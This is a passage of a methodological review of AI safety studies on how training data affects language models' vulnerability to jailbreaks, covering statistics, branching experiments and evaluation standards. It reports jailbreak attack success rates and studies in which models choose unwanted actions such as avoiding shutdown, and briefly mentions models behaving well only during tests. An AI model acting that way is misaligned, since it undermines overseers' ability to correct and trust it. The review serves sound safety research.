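| Lexical variety of responses | 0.670 and 0.636 | 0.757 to 0.882 | −0.71 | 0.11 |

Without the harmful datasets, four of the six correlations change sign. The new values mean very little on their own, because they come from four models whose results differ by a few requests. But the sign changes show that the published pattern comes from the two harmful datasets, which are also longer, more toxic and more negative in tone than the others.

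Some of the six findings also duplicate each other. Response length and the lexical variety of responses rank the datasets in exactly opposite orders, as expected, since longer texts repeat more words. Their correlations are therefore 0.714 and −0.714, with identical p-values. Whether length or lexical variety matters cannot be determined from these six rankings.

It is easy to explain a correlation after the fact, even when you have its direction wrong. *Accidental Misalignment* interprets two of the six correlations backwards. For instance, it suggests that emotionally negative prompts may preserve safety, which sounds about as plausible as the opposite, but models trained on more negative prompts tended to be easier to attack.

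### From correlation to mediation

Pandey and colleagues first changed the data to try to find out whether the correlations were causal. In the 2025 version, they removed the 20% of examples that scored worst on one of the six features, fine-tuned again, and repeated one attack. They did this for each feature, using both the cybersecurity dataset and the second harmful dataset.

In the cybersecurity dataset, each of the six removals cut the ASR by 5.56%, from 18 successes out of 80 to 17. The paper suggests that the features have a similar impact in this field, but a simpler explanation could be that the same borderline request failed all six times. In the harmful dataset, the six removals prevented between zero and seven successes. Seven is more interesting, but removing a fifth of a harmful dataset also leaves less harmful data to learn from, and the paper didn't compare this with removing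 a fifth at random.

The conference version replaced this experiment with a mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In its simplest form, it fits two equations:

mediator = a × treatment + error

outcome = b × mediator + c × treatment + error

The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is c, and the total effect is their sum. The treatment was a feature such as prompt toxicity. The mediator was drift, or how much the model's internal signals changed between consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved every 50 training steps). The outcome was the ASR at those checkpoints.

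| Feature | Indirect effect (p) | Direct effect (p) | Total effect (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.06 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.047) |
| Prompt length | −0.60 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.71) | −0.72 (0.043) |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 (0.18) | −0.01 (0.98) | −0.60 (0.047) |
| Lexical variety of prompts | 0.68 (0.12) | −0.03 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.047) |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 (<0.001) | 0.84 (0.59) | 0.94 (0.039) |
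| Lexical variety of responses | −0.89 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.79) | −0.77 (0.045) |

The paper concludes that response toxicity has a direct effect, "clarifying the link between harmful labels and attack success". The estimate is large, but its p-value is 0.59, so an estimate this large would be unsurprising even if there were no direct effect. The paper also says that the sentiment and lexical variety of prompts work mainly through drift, although neither indirect effect is significant.

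All six total effects have p-values between 0.039 and 0.047. Six separate causes would normally produce p-values that vary far more, which suggests that the tests mostly repeat one comparison, between harmful and harmless data. None passes a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0083, and correcting for only six is lenient because the features came from a list of thirteen.

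One of the six, prompt length, doesn't seem to belong in the table. According to the paper, the significant features went into the mediation analysis, but prompt length's correlation with ASR had a p-value of 0.32. The table also leaves out response length. The negative sign fits prompt length and not response length, which suggests that the row isn't just mislabeled. The conclusion lists prompt length first among the features that influence safety.

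The outcome had also changed, because Pandey and colleagues used a different attack at the checkpoints, one that works directly on the numbers that represent words in a model. It succeeded on 62.5% of requests before fine-tuning. Over ten checkpoints, its success rate averaged 69% and 70% for the two harmful datasets and between 61% and 66% for the others. At the last checkpoint, the cybersecurity model was as vulnerable as one of the harmful models and slightly more vulnerable than the other. The paper describes "limited consistent trends" in these rates. The mediation analysis therefore explains a much smaller difference than the one that made the study interesting.

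Even with better numbers, a mediation analysis gives causal effects only if nothing else influences any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. Here the harmful content of a dataset is plausibly a confounder that influences all three, and splitting the effect into two parts doesn't correct for it. Harmful content makes the text more toxic, gives the model something new to learn (average drift was largest for the two harmful datasets), and trains the model to comply.

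### What the study does show

Fine-tuning on harmful data made the model much easier to attack. It raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 24 and 43 points, with large increases under all three searches. The ASR for plain harmful requests also rose, from 17% for the original model to 57% and 62%. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 2 points, so the fine-tuned models had kept most of their general knowledge.

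Pandey and colleagues also repeated one attack on two other base models. The harmful datasets raised the attack success rate by 18 and 31 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by about the same for Falcon-7B. The harmless datasets raised it by at most 1.2 points on either model. These results support the finding about harmful data, but they are not independent evidence for the thirteen features because they come from the same six datasets.

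One training run per dataset isn't enough to tell whether the harmless datasets did any damage. All four fine-tuned Llama models did slightly worse than the original model against the searches, but on 400 plain requests they complied with zero to three more than the original did. Other experiments have found that harmless data can weaken safety, so the small increases may be real.

The authors do call the study exploratory in both versions, and the earlier one describes its results as preliminary and mentions possible confounding. They also published all thirteen correlations and the averages behind them, which readers need to check the analysis. The six features are reasonable ideas for later experiments. The problem is the causal language, which the authors strengthened in the conference version without adding any datasets.

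### Correction and its price

Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple tests. Some reject correction altogether because it hides real effects, and others require it only in confirmatory studies, which test hypotheses fixed in advance. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers should correct if and only if they emphasize some results because of their small p-values. The correction should then cover all the tests from which they picked those results.

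By this rule, even an exploratory study needs a correction if it selects results by their p-values. Pandey and colleagues could have simply listed thirteen uncorrected p-values. But they highlighted six of them and built the next analysis on those, so they needed to correct for thirteen. Hoffmann and colleagues discuss a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds that only the third works, and argues that no correction is needed because each dose was a separate question. Under the rule, the company does need the correction if it goes on to market the third dose, because it has then picked a result by its p-value.

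Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect has only a 46% chance after a Bonferroni correction for thirteen tests. Methods that control the false discovery rate reduce power less. The most common one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, so the threshold is less strict when more of the p-values are small.

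The solution for this question is to use more datasets. An observed correlation of 0.714 would pass the Bonferroni threshold with about 15 independent datasets. If the true correlation is 0.714, a study would need about 22 independent datasets to have an 80% chance of passing.

### Testing on new datasets

Pandey and colleagues chose their features by looking at six datasets, then tested them on models trained on the same six. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. In one of its examples, nerve cells show no overall response to a treatment. The researchers then split the cells by their activity before treatment and find that the quiet cells became more active and the active ones less so. Splitting the cells this way can produce that pattern from noise alone, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

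Using data twice is a problem when the test result depends on how the data were selected even if there is no effect. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites this condition and objects to the blanket claim that using data twice invalidates statistical inference. The condition holds here because features that separated the two harmful datasets passed the first step, and the same separation helps them in the second.

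A cleaner approach is to use the first six datasets to pick one feature, then test only that feature on new datasets. The second test needs no correction for the other twelve features, but it still needs enough datasets. With six new ones, a single rank correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant. Each new dataset also requires another round of training and attacks, and Pandey and colleagues already cite a limit of 6,000 GPU hours.

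New data doesn't by itself remove confounding. If the new collection also mixes harmful and harmless datasets, the harmful ones will probably be more toxic again, and the same confounding will reproduce the old correlation. A test of response length should use new datasets that are all harmless but differ in length.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting the data. It doesn't forbid exploration, but it shows readers which results the researchers predicted and which they came across. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than others, which is what one would expect if they contain fewer false positives. (Researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence.)

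For a jailbreak study, the plan would name the base model, the datasets, the attacks, the judge and its exact version, the number of attempts, and the test that decides the question. In Vaccaro's template, researchers also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This matters because a plan that looks strict may have been chosen after fifteen earlier versions failed. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a series of studies of safety instructions given to groups of language models, shows that such plans are practical. Its first study was exploratory, the later ones were preregistered, and the record for one of them includes two updates made because models had to be replaced.

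Preregistration normally protects against selective analysis because the data don't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a released language model is always available, so anyone can run the whole experiment in private, find a version that works, and then register it. They propose registering the experiment together with a rule for which future models qualify, and running it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

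They tried this on two labelling tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they judged whether people had eaten less on the second of two ordinary days. Of the setups that produced the false finding on one model, 73.9% in the first task and 72.7% in the second failed to produce it on the next model. When Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own experiment, six of seven such setups failed to produce the false finding on the new model.

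The figure for the second task is less impressive than it seems. A setup counted as successful if at least 53% of 100 answers favoured the second day. If each model had answered by coin flip, 69% of successes would have failed on the next model. The method is meant to stop chance findings, among others, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well it works against a setup that misleads many models in the same way. About a quarter of the false findings did carry over.

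The method has particular drawbacks in safety research. It delays the result until a suitable model comes out, and it changes the question from whether a dataset weakens one model to whether it also weakens the next. The answers can differ without either being wrong, because the effect of a treatment depends on the rest of the training recipe. For a study of fine-tuning data, it might be better to register the analysis first and then apply it to datasets that someone else selects.

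### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Researchers can also run all the defensible analyses and publish all the results, which is called a multiverse analysis. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) did this for a published study with four outcomes and found 3,072 reasonable ways to analyse its data. Only six reproduced the original findings on all four outcomes. In about a third, at least one of the original claims was not significant, and for some outcomes many analyses supported the opposite claim.

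Showing how even two choices affected the results for the six datasets would have helped readers. The p-value rises from 0.00087 to 0.14 when the analysis counts six cases instead of 18, and four of six correlations change sign depending on whether the harmful datasets are included.

A multiverse analysis gives a range of results without an overall conclusion, but it can be combined with a correction for multiple testing. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats the different analyses of one question as a set of tests and corrects the smallest p-value accordingly. Because the method accounts for the overlap between analyses, it usually loses less power than a Bonferroni correction.

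The set should also include only well-justified analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can bury a real effect. For example, an analysis that counts 18 cases in the study of six datasets is mistaken and should be left out. The paper also notes that AI systems can now generate such sets of analyses, which gives a researcher who wants a particular answer many more results to choose from. Publishing the list of analyses before running them would prevent that kind of selection.

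## Experiments that isolate a cause

The six fine-tuning datasets that Pandey and colleagues compared all differed at once in harmfulness, toxicity, length and tone, so no analysis of the results could separate the effects of these properties. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models that differ only in the data being studied. A few groups have done this for pretraining, where it costs the most.

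### Branching from one run

The way to isolate a cause that takes the least compute is to pretrain a model partway, copy it, and continue training each copy on different text. The copies share the same random starting weights and the same training data before the split, so neither can explain a difference between them.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* compared six branches of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, that split off after 49 billion tokens of training. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic teaching material. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticized or revised them. Every branch then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some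 of which taught it to refuse, and the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers.

The preference training rewarded helpfulness and gradually removed the refusals. The table compares two of the branches on plain harmful requests from three benchmarks, with results averaged over three seeds.

| | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before preference training | 89.5% | 88.2% |
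| Points lost on AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Points lost on BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Points lost on XSTest (unsafe part) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average loss | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety branch started 1.3 points lower and finished about 7 points higher, so a higher starting score can't explain the result. Another model, which skipped the extra 500 million tokens, dropped 37.8 points. Continuing to train on web text reduced that drop by 5.6 points, and using safety text instead reduced it by another 8.2. Without the web branch, someone might have attributed the full 13.8-point reduction to the safety text.

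The researchers also tested other explanations. The safety corpus was small, so the model had trained on it 2.3 times, but a version trained on it only once kept most of the protection. In another test, they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

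The researchers compared all six branches using the F statistic, which divides the variance between branches by the variance between seeds of the same branch and should be around 1 if the branches are alike. F was 3.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 16.4 after preference training. With six branches and three seeds each, an F of 3.3 already corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so the branches probably weren't quite as well matched at the start as the researchers suggest. They based their description on separate comparisons of the safety branch with each of the others (p-values from 0.07 to 0.46), but with three seeds such tests easily miss real differences. The increase in F from supervised fine-tuning to preference training is still large.

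A response counted as a refusal if one of ten phrases appeared near its beginning, and a trained classifier gave similar results. But a check for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two branches. The safety branch also kept more of its refusals on harmless or borderline requests. Its advantage there was 13.5 points, compared with 3.1 on AdvBench in the same check. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse. None of the requests were jailbreaks, so whether the text makes a model harder to jailbreak is unknown.

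### What a single parent leaves open

All six branches descend from one run. To see what this leaves untested, write a branch's refusal rate, apart from a constant, as

y = parent + text + (parent × text) + e₁ + e₂

The first term is chance variation between parent runs, and the second is the average effect of the text. The third is how much the text's effect on this parent differs from that average. The last two are random variation from training on the final text (e₁) and from everything afterwards (e₂).

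Subtracting one branch from another removes the first term, which is the great advantage of branching. In the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, the luck of the pretraining run alone would give two separately pretrained models a gap with a standard deviation of 2.7 × √2, or 3.8 points. The other terms remain. With one parent and three seeds for the later stages, the variance of the difference between two branches is

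2 × (σ²(parent × text) + σ²(e₁) + σ²(e₂)/3)

The seeds in this study cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training and testing, so adding more would reduce only the variation from those stages. The researchers apparently trained each branch on its final text just once, so the 95% interval of 8.2 ± 2.2 points applies only to two particular checkpoints. Counting the seeds as three independent tests of safety text would be pseudo-replication.

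Testing a second parent helps more than running further seeds would. The researchers repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family, where the safety text saved 14.8 points. Both effects go the same way, which is encouraging. But if these two parents were the only evidence about parents in general, the 95% interval for the average effect would be roughly ±40 points, because two cases are too few to estimate the spread well. One side effect already differed between them. On Pythia, the safety branch refused harmless or borderline requests no more often than the web branch.

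The texts raise the same problem, since each kind of content is represented by only one corpus. The synthetic teaching material isn't about safety, but the branch trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch (p = 0.59). The teaching branch's protection was less consistent across benchmarks, however. A second safety corpus and a second set of teaching material would show whether the protection comes from the subject or from some other feature of these texts.

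### Pretraining with and without the data

Branching can't show what happens when some text is missing from the whole of pretraining. That takes at least two full runs.

*Deep Ignorance* pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Its stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Some of the remaining text was repeated so that all models got the same amount of training. When models trained on filtered data had to rate each answer to a test question on this topic separately, they scored no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

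This is good evidence that removing the text removes the knowledge. The error bars come from repeated attacks rather than repeated pretraining, but chance is an unlikely explanation because knowledge scores vary little between runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 13 benchmarks of knowledge and skills, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.2 and 2.2 points. (They kept the order of the data fixed, so the full variation may be somewhat larger.)

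The *Deep Ignorance* experiment provides much less evidence about jailbreaks. The researchers attacked their models with prompts and further fine-tuning, and the filtered models resisted unusually well. But the attacks were meant to elicit facts, and the models whose only safeguard was filtering had never learned to refuse, so there was no refusal to overcome.

This may also explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that toxic text can help. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model may need to see bad examples to control a general tendency, such as toxicity, whereas it learns precise facts from a small number of documents and doesn't learn them if those documents are removed. The paper also reports attacks on another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful content in general. These models had no consistent advantage over unfiltered ones. The explanation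 is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies with different model sizes, post-training and outcomes. A direct test would apply both kinds of filter to one training recipe and measure both knowledge and refusal.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one that the AI's developers would want and one that they wouldn't, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the unwanted action.

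| Pretraining data | Scenarios used to write the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, including on scenarios nobody had written documents for. This model also lost some general ability, but a model that fails to understand the questions should drift towards 50%, not 6%.

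The evidence for harm from the other documents is weak. They added 6 points on one set of scenarios and nothing on the other. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% may not reflect any preference. After post-training, this model chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. The effect of removing AI discussion is larger but harder to interpret, because the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, many of which contained nothing negative about AI.

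Tice and colleagues trained each version once. Their error bars show variation between eight wordings of the questions, not between training runs. They acknowledge that they couldn't afford more seeds and cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable. The ten runs by Madaan and colleagues support that for knowledge and skills, but the jailbreak results of Chang and colleagues show that it needn't hold for safety. Variation between runs could explain a gap of 6 points but is unlikely to explain one of 36.

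Asking a model to choose between two actions doesn't test its resistance to jailbreaks either. This study and *Deep Ignorance* also aren't fully independent, because Tice and colleagues started their control from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. If that model's training run was unusual, it distorts the comparisons in both studies.

### Varying the dose

If some text causes an effect, the amount of text should normally matter. The experiment that branched OLMo tested this in two ways. One test kept the safety text at 500 million tokens but added it to older and older versions of the model.

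| Tokens read before the split | Safety text as a share of these | Refusal saved, compared with web text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

(The first figure is higher than the earlier 8.2 because these tests still included some requests that also appear in the safety text.)

An older model may be harder to change, however much safety text it sees. So the researchers also went back to the version at 49 billion tokens and reduced the safety text to 50 million and then 5 million tokens, giving shares of about 0.1% and 0.01%. The effect was clear at 0.1% and nearly absent at 0.01%. Both series show the same trend, so the share of training probably matters. The exact curve is uncertain because the 3.0 in the table has a standard deviation of 4.5 across three seeds, which is compatible with either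 no effect or the full 9 points.

The fading effect is a practical problem. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% dose would be 40 billion tokens of safety text, about 180 times the size of these researchers' corpus.

Li and colleagues applied preference training to models whose training data contained different shares of 4chan text, then scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. On one benchmark, the score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. Testing only the models with 0% and 20% would have missed the rise after 15%.

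The jailbreak test covered only 0% and 10%, so it is unknown whether jailbreaks follow the same curve. The toxic model also did better only under strong steering, which damaged it more than it damaged the clean model. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was about 42% higher than the clean model's under the same steering. Some of its apparent resistance may have been an inability to write a useful answer.

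Spreading a fixed number of runs over more doses makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Suppose a researcher has twelve runs and the effect follows a straight line. With two runs at each of six doses from 0 to 25%, the standard error of the total change is 0.85 times the standard deviation between runs. With six runs at each end, it is 0.58 times, but the researcher could not detect a curve if there were one.

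A dose series also cannot show which of a treatment's several features caused an effect, since 4chan text could produce a smooth curve whether its toxicity or its tone was responsible.

### Reversing the treatment

Researchers can also try to undo an effect or produce its opposite. The OLMo team trained two branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference training then lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. The content was the same in both branches, so it can't explain the difference. Apparently, the 500 million tokens of web text that followed the safety text in the second case undid its protection.

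Tice and colleagues trained one model on each of two sets of synthetic documents. The sets covered the same scenarios in similar numbers and differed mainly in whether the AI chose the good or the bad action. Comparing these two models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with a model trained on ordinary text, because it rules out the documents' subject and artificial style as causes of any difference. The two models still differed by 34 points (6% against 40%) on scenarios that the documents did not cover.

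*Deep Ignorance* asked the filtered models questions about biology papers and gave them the abstracts, which contained the answers. The models did well, so they could still read and reason about the subject and lacked only the facts.

A failed reversal is harder to interpret. When the same researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, the models recovered little of the missing knowledge. The filter could still be the cause. It removed around 42 billion tokens, if the removed documents were of average length, and a short period of fine-tuning may not make up for their absence throughout pretraining. Reversal is a valid test only when later training can undo the effects of earlier training.

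### Small models and shortcuts

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. König and colleagues call a small model that stands in for a large one a "proxy", and they stress that experiments on proxies can't show by themselves that a result holds for larger models, so it has to be tested on those too.

Proxies have sometimes worked very well. For example, König and colleagues cite a group that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But most of these successes involve how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Several groups also found that their predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, so such predictions may fail in studies of training data, because those studies have to change the mix.

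Some abilities appear only beyond a certain scale, and smaller experiments can't detect an effect on them. Madaan and colleagues found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter models were still at chance after training on 210 billion tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model stayed at chance until about 800 billion tokens, then suddenly improved. Anyone comparing two datasets before that point would have concluded that the data made no difference. A better test can sometimes help. Progress was visible much earlier when the models instead rated the text of each answer without seeing the options listed.

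There is some evidence on filtering out knowledge across model sizes. *Deep Ignorance* notes that another group reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of its own. There is no comparable evidence for the effects of toxic text or safety text on jailbreaks.

The other kind of shortcut replaces the treatment. König and colleagues count both fine-tuning a finished model and continuing from a saved checkpoint as substitutes for training from scratch, so branching is also a shortcut if the question is about the whole of pretraining. In the study by Tice and colleagues, this shortcut worked for one kind of document and may have failed for another. Documents about well-behaved AI helped nearly as much when they were added only at the very end of pretraining. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared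 with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. But documents about badly behaved AI left the post-trained model *better* behaved than the control when spread over all of pretraining, while some of the versions that added them late stayed worse. With one run per version, the reversal could be noise. If it's real, a late-stage experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion about pretraining.

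Fine-tuning on toxic text has another drawback as a substitute for pretraining on it. Fine-tuning comes after safety training and can overwrite it, whereas pretraining comes before safety training and may make it work better or worse. The same dataset could easily do harm at one stage and good at the other.

### The price of a pretraining run

These shortcuts exist because full runs take so much compute. Li and colleagues needed fewer than 200 chip-hours for each of their one-billion-parameter models. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten larger models, which took about 15,000 hours each on Nvidia's A100 chips. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours per run on the newer H100. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training its models with 25 seeds would cost around 10 million dollars, and gives this as the reason for training each model only once.

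If safety varied as much between runs of these larger models as it does between runs of small ones, detecting a 5-point difference between two datasets would take eight runs per dataset. At the rate Tice and colleagues report, those 16 runs would take 320,000 H100-hours. Varying the dose or testing a second corpus would take more.

Branching from several parents would take much less computing time. Someone could take the three DataDecide runs for one dataset, continue each separately on safety text and on web text for another 1% of its training, and then safety-train and test all six models. Going by the computing times that Chang and colleagues report, this would take about 240 chip-hours, a third of the time needed to pretrain one new model of the same size.

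## What evidence a causal claim should need

Careful training experiments are expensive, so researchers will also keep publishing weaker evidence. This does little harm if they claim no more than that evidence supports. Several groups have proposed rules for this kind of research, each covering part of the problem.

### Three proposals

König and colleagues focus on where researchers get their models. For each research strategy, they draw up a validity profile showing which kinds of validity are most at risk.

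| Strategy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Experiments on smaller models | The effect may not hold for larger ones (external validity) |
| Substitute treatments or outcomes | The study may answer a different question (construct validity) |
| Comparisons of released models | Confounding and selection (internal validity) |
| Comparisons within a single training run | The cases affect one another (internal validity) |

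Researchers can make comparisons within a single training run by treating parts of the training data as separate cases. To measure memorization, for example, they might compare documents that were in the training data with documents that weren't. One run can then supply thousands of cases, because the model's memorization of each document is a separate outcome. This wouldn't work for jailbreaks, since every document contributes to the same attack success rate.

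König and colleagues found no strategy without a serious weakness. A study that combines two strategies has the weaknesses of both, so they advise pursuing several in parallel instead. Suppose that large released models trained on more forum text have higher ASRs, and that adding forum text also raises the ASR of small models in an experiment. Confounding could explain the pattern among the released models, but not the experimental result. That result might not hold for large models, but the pattern among the released models suggests that it does.

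The profiles don't specify how many training runs are enough, or what a paper with a given weakness may still claim. They also leave out most problems with measuring safety, which König and colleagues consider "mostly orthogonal" to their subject.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, compare only comparable quantities, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. They add that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Others can rarely repair a bad comparison afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

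These recommendations don't address how the models were trained. Even a perfectly measured difference between two models could come from any of the differences in their training recipes. Chouldechova and colleagues also leave out attacks that require access to a model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service, though these attacks matter a good deal for models that anyone can download.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidelines in *Position*, which first appeared in March 2025. They show how much small technical choices affect results. One gradient-based search succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests to the same Llama model, depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision, and on 47% without a system prompt.

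They also ran the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.3 million responses, and found that disagreement between them varied by up to 24% from model to model. All four models in that comparison derived from Mistral-7B, so a judge may not score models consistently even when they are fine-tuned from the same base model.

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger sets of requests, documented settings, equal budgets for attacks, and several judges backed by a manual check of perhaps 100 responses. They want researchers to report how often a model refuses harmless requests alongside its attack success rate. They also want reviewers to reject papers that ignore such practices. But their recommendations don't include repeated training runs, so a study that trains only one model per dataset could follow them all.

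### The case against stricter testing

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small sets of requests let researchers test ideas quickly and cheaply, and are enough to detect large effects. Judges are imperfect, but they keep improving, and language is too ambiguous for perfect rules. Models might also learn to behave well during tests, in which case studying their internal workings could be more useful than scoring their responses more precisely. Finally, machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved greatly while researchers criticized the usual metrics as biased.

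The point about large effects is right, and it applies to training runs too. The argument from progress is less convincing for causal claims. People can see that a new image generator is better, whatever the metric showed. But a company that filters forum text out of its training data never sees the model it would have built otherwise, so a mistaken belief about forum text can survive for years. Beyer and colleagues also give a counterexample from image recognition, where a decade of research on attacks has left the problem largely unsolved. They blame this partly on faulty evaluations.

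### What official evaluators recommend

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards yet existed for evaluations of general-purpose AI. They proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's Code of Practice now requires model evaluations to demonstrate all of these except portability.

That requirement appears in a footnote to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a ten-member international network of government evaluators. The network asks evaluators to work out how many test items they need, check automated judges against people on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. Evaluators should also keep the items used to tune prompts separate from those in the final test. The network calls preregistration best practice. Under its strict definition, evaluators approve a draft report of the results before they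 start preparing the model for testing.

However, the guidance doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, which are most of what a jailbreak study does. It also leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), the draft practices include reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing beyond what a benchmark covers.

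NIST's *New Report* on statistical models distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Studies of training also need to generalize from the models that were trained to others that the same recipe could have produced.

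Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have developed a method that could be extended to do this. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use multilevel models, which have a separate term for each level at which results vary. In UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the method, the levels include repeated answers, questions, subject areas and language models. A study of training could use

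log-odds of success = baseline + τ × treatment + run + request + (run × request)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The treatment variable is 1 for models that received the treatment and 0 for the others, and τ is the treatment's effect. The run term represents chance differences between training runs, and the request term represents the difficulty of each request. The last term allows different runs to break on different requests.

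Leaving out both terms that involve the run would bring back pseudo-replication. With only one run per dataset, the data can't separate τ from the run term. A Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with prior assumptions, could take the size of the run term from earlier experiments. Its conclusion would then depend on how similar those experiments were to the new one.

Other new tools suit finished models better than studies of training. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, free software for small samples scored by automated judges. The paper acknowledges that it has no recommendations for comparing independent samples, a design it describes as uncommon in AI evaluation. Comparing two groups of separately trained models requires that design.

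### A graded standard

Beyer and colleagues would let researchers use a small set of requests for quick experiments but expect the full set for headline claims. The same idea works for training runs. The standard below is this reference's own proposal, and no journal or agency has adopted it. It ties the wording of a claim about a property X to the evidence for it. (An arm is a group of runs that get the same treatment.)

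| Evidence | Wording a paper may use | Minimum to report |
|---|---|---|
| Association across released models | "Among these models, those with X had higher ASRs, so X may be a cause." | How the researchers chose the models; families and release dates; other known differences; results within families; every property tested |
| One controlled change, with one run per arm | "The model we trained with X had a higher ASR than the one we trained without it." | What changed and what stayed the same; a capability test; the likely variation between runs, or a statement that it is unknown |
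| Several runs per arm, with matched controls | "In this recipe, X raises the ASR under these attacks by this much." | The result of every run; a main test fixed in advance; a confidence interval; results for each attack type; the judge's errors in each arm |
| Replication across model families, attack types and judges | "X makes language models easier to jailbreak." | The range of models tested; results for every family, attack type and judge, including exceptions |

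Every study should also report its definition of success, its list of requests, the number of attempts, the exact version of the judge and the technical settings. As Maple and colleagues recommend, it should include results for every attack setting the researchers tried.

Adding more released models to a comparison never turns an association into a causal finding. Closer matching helps, as when a developer has made a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same base. Researchers can then say which confounders the matching rules out, but they should still claim only that reasoning training may explain a difference in safety.

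Researchers can't simply attribute a difference in a single controlled comparison to the change they made, because two runs on identical data also differ. Very large gaps should be an exception. In the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, two single runs on equally safe datasets would differ by more than 9.5 points only about one time in twenty. For a gap of 30 points in similar models, "X probably caused this" would be a reasonable claim.

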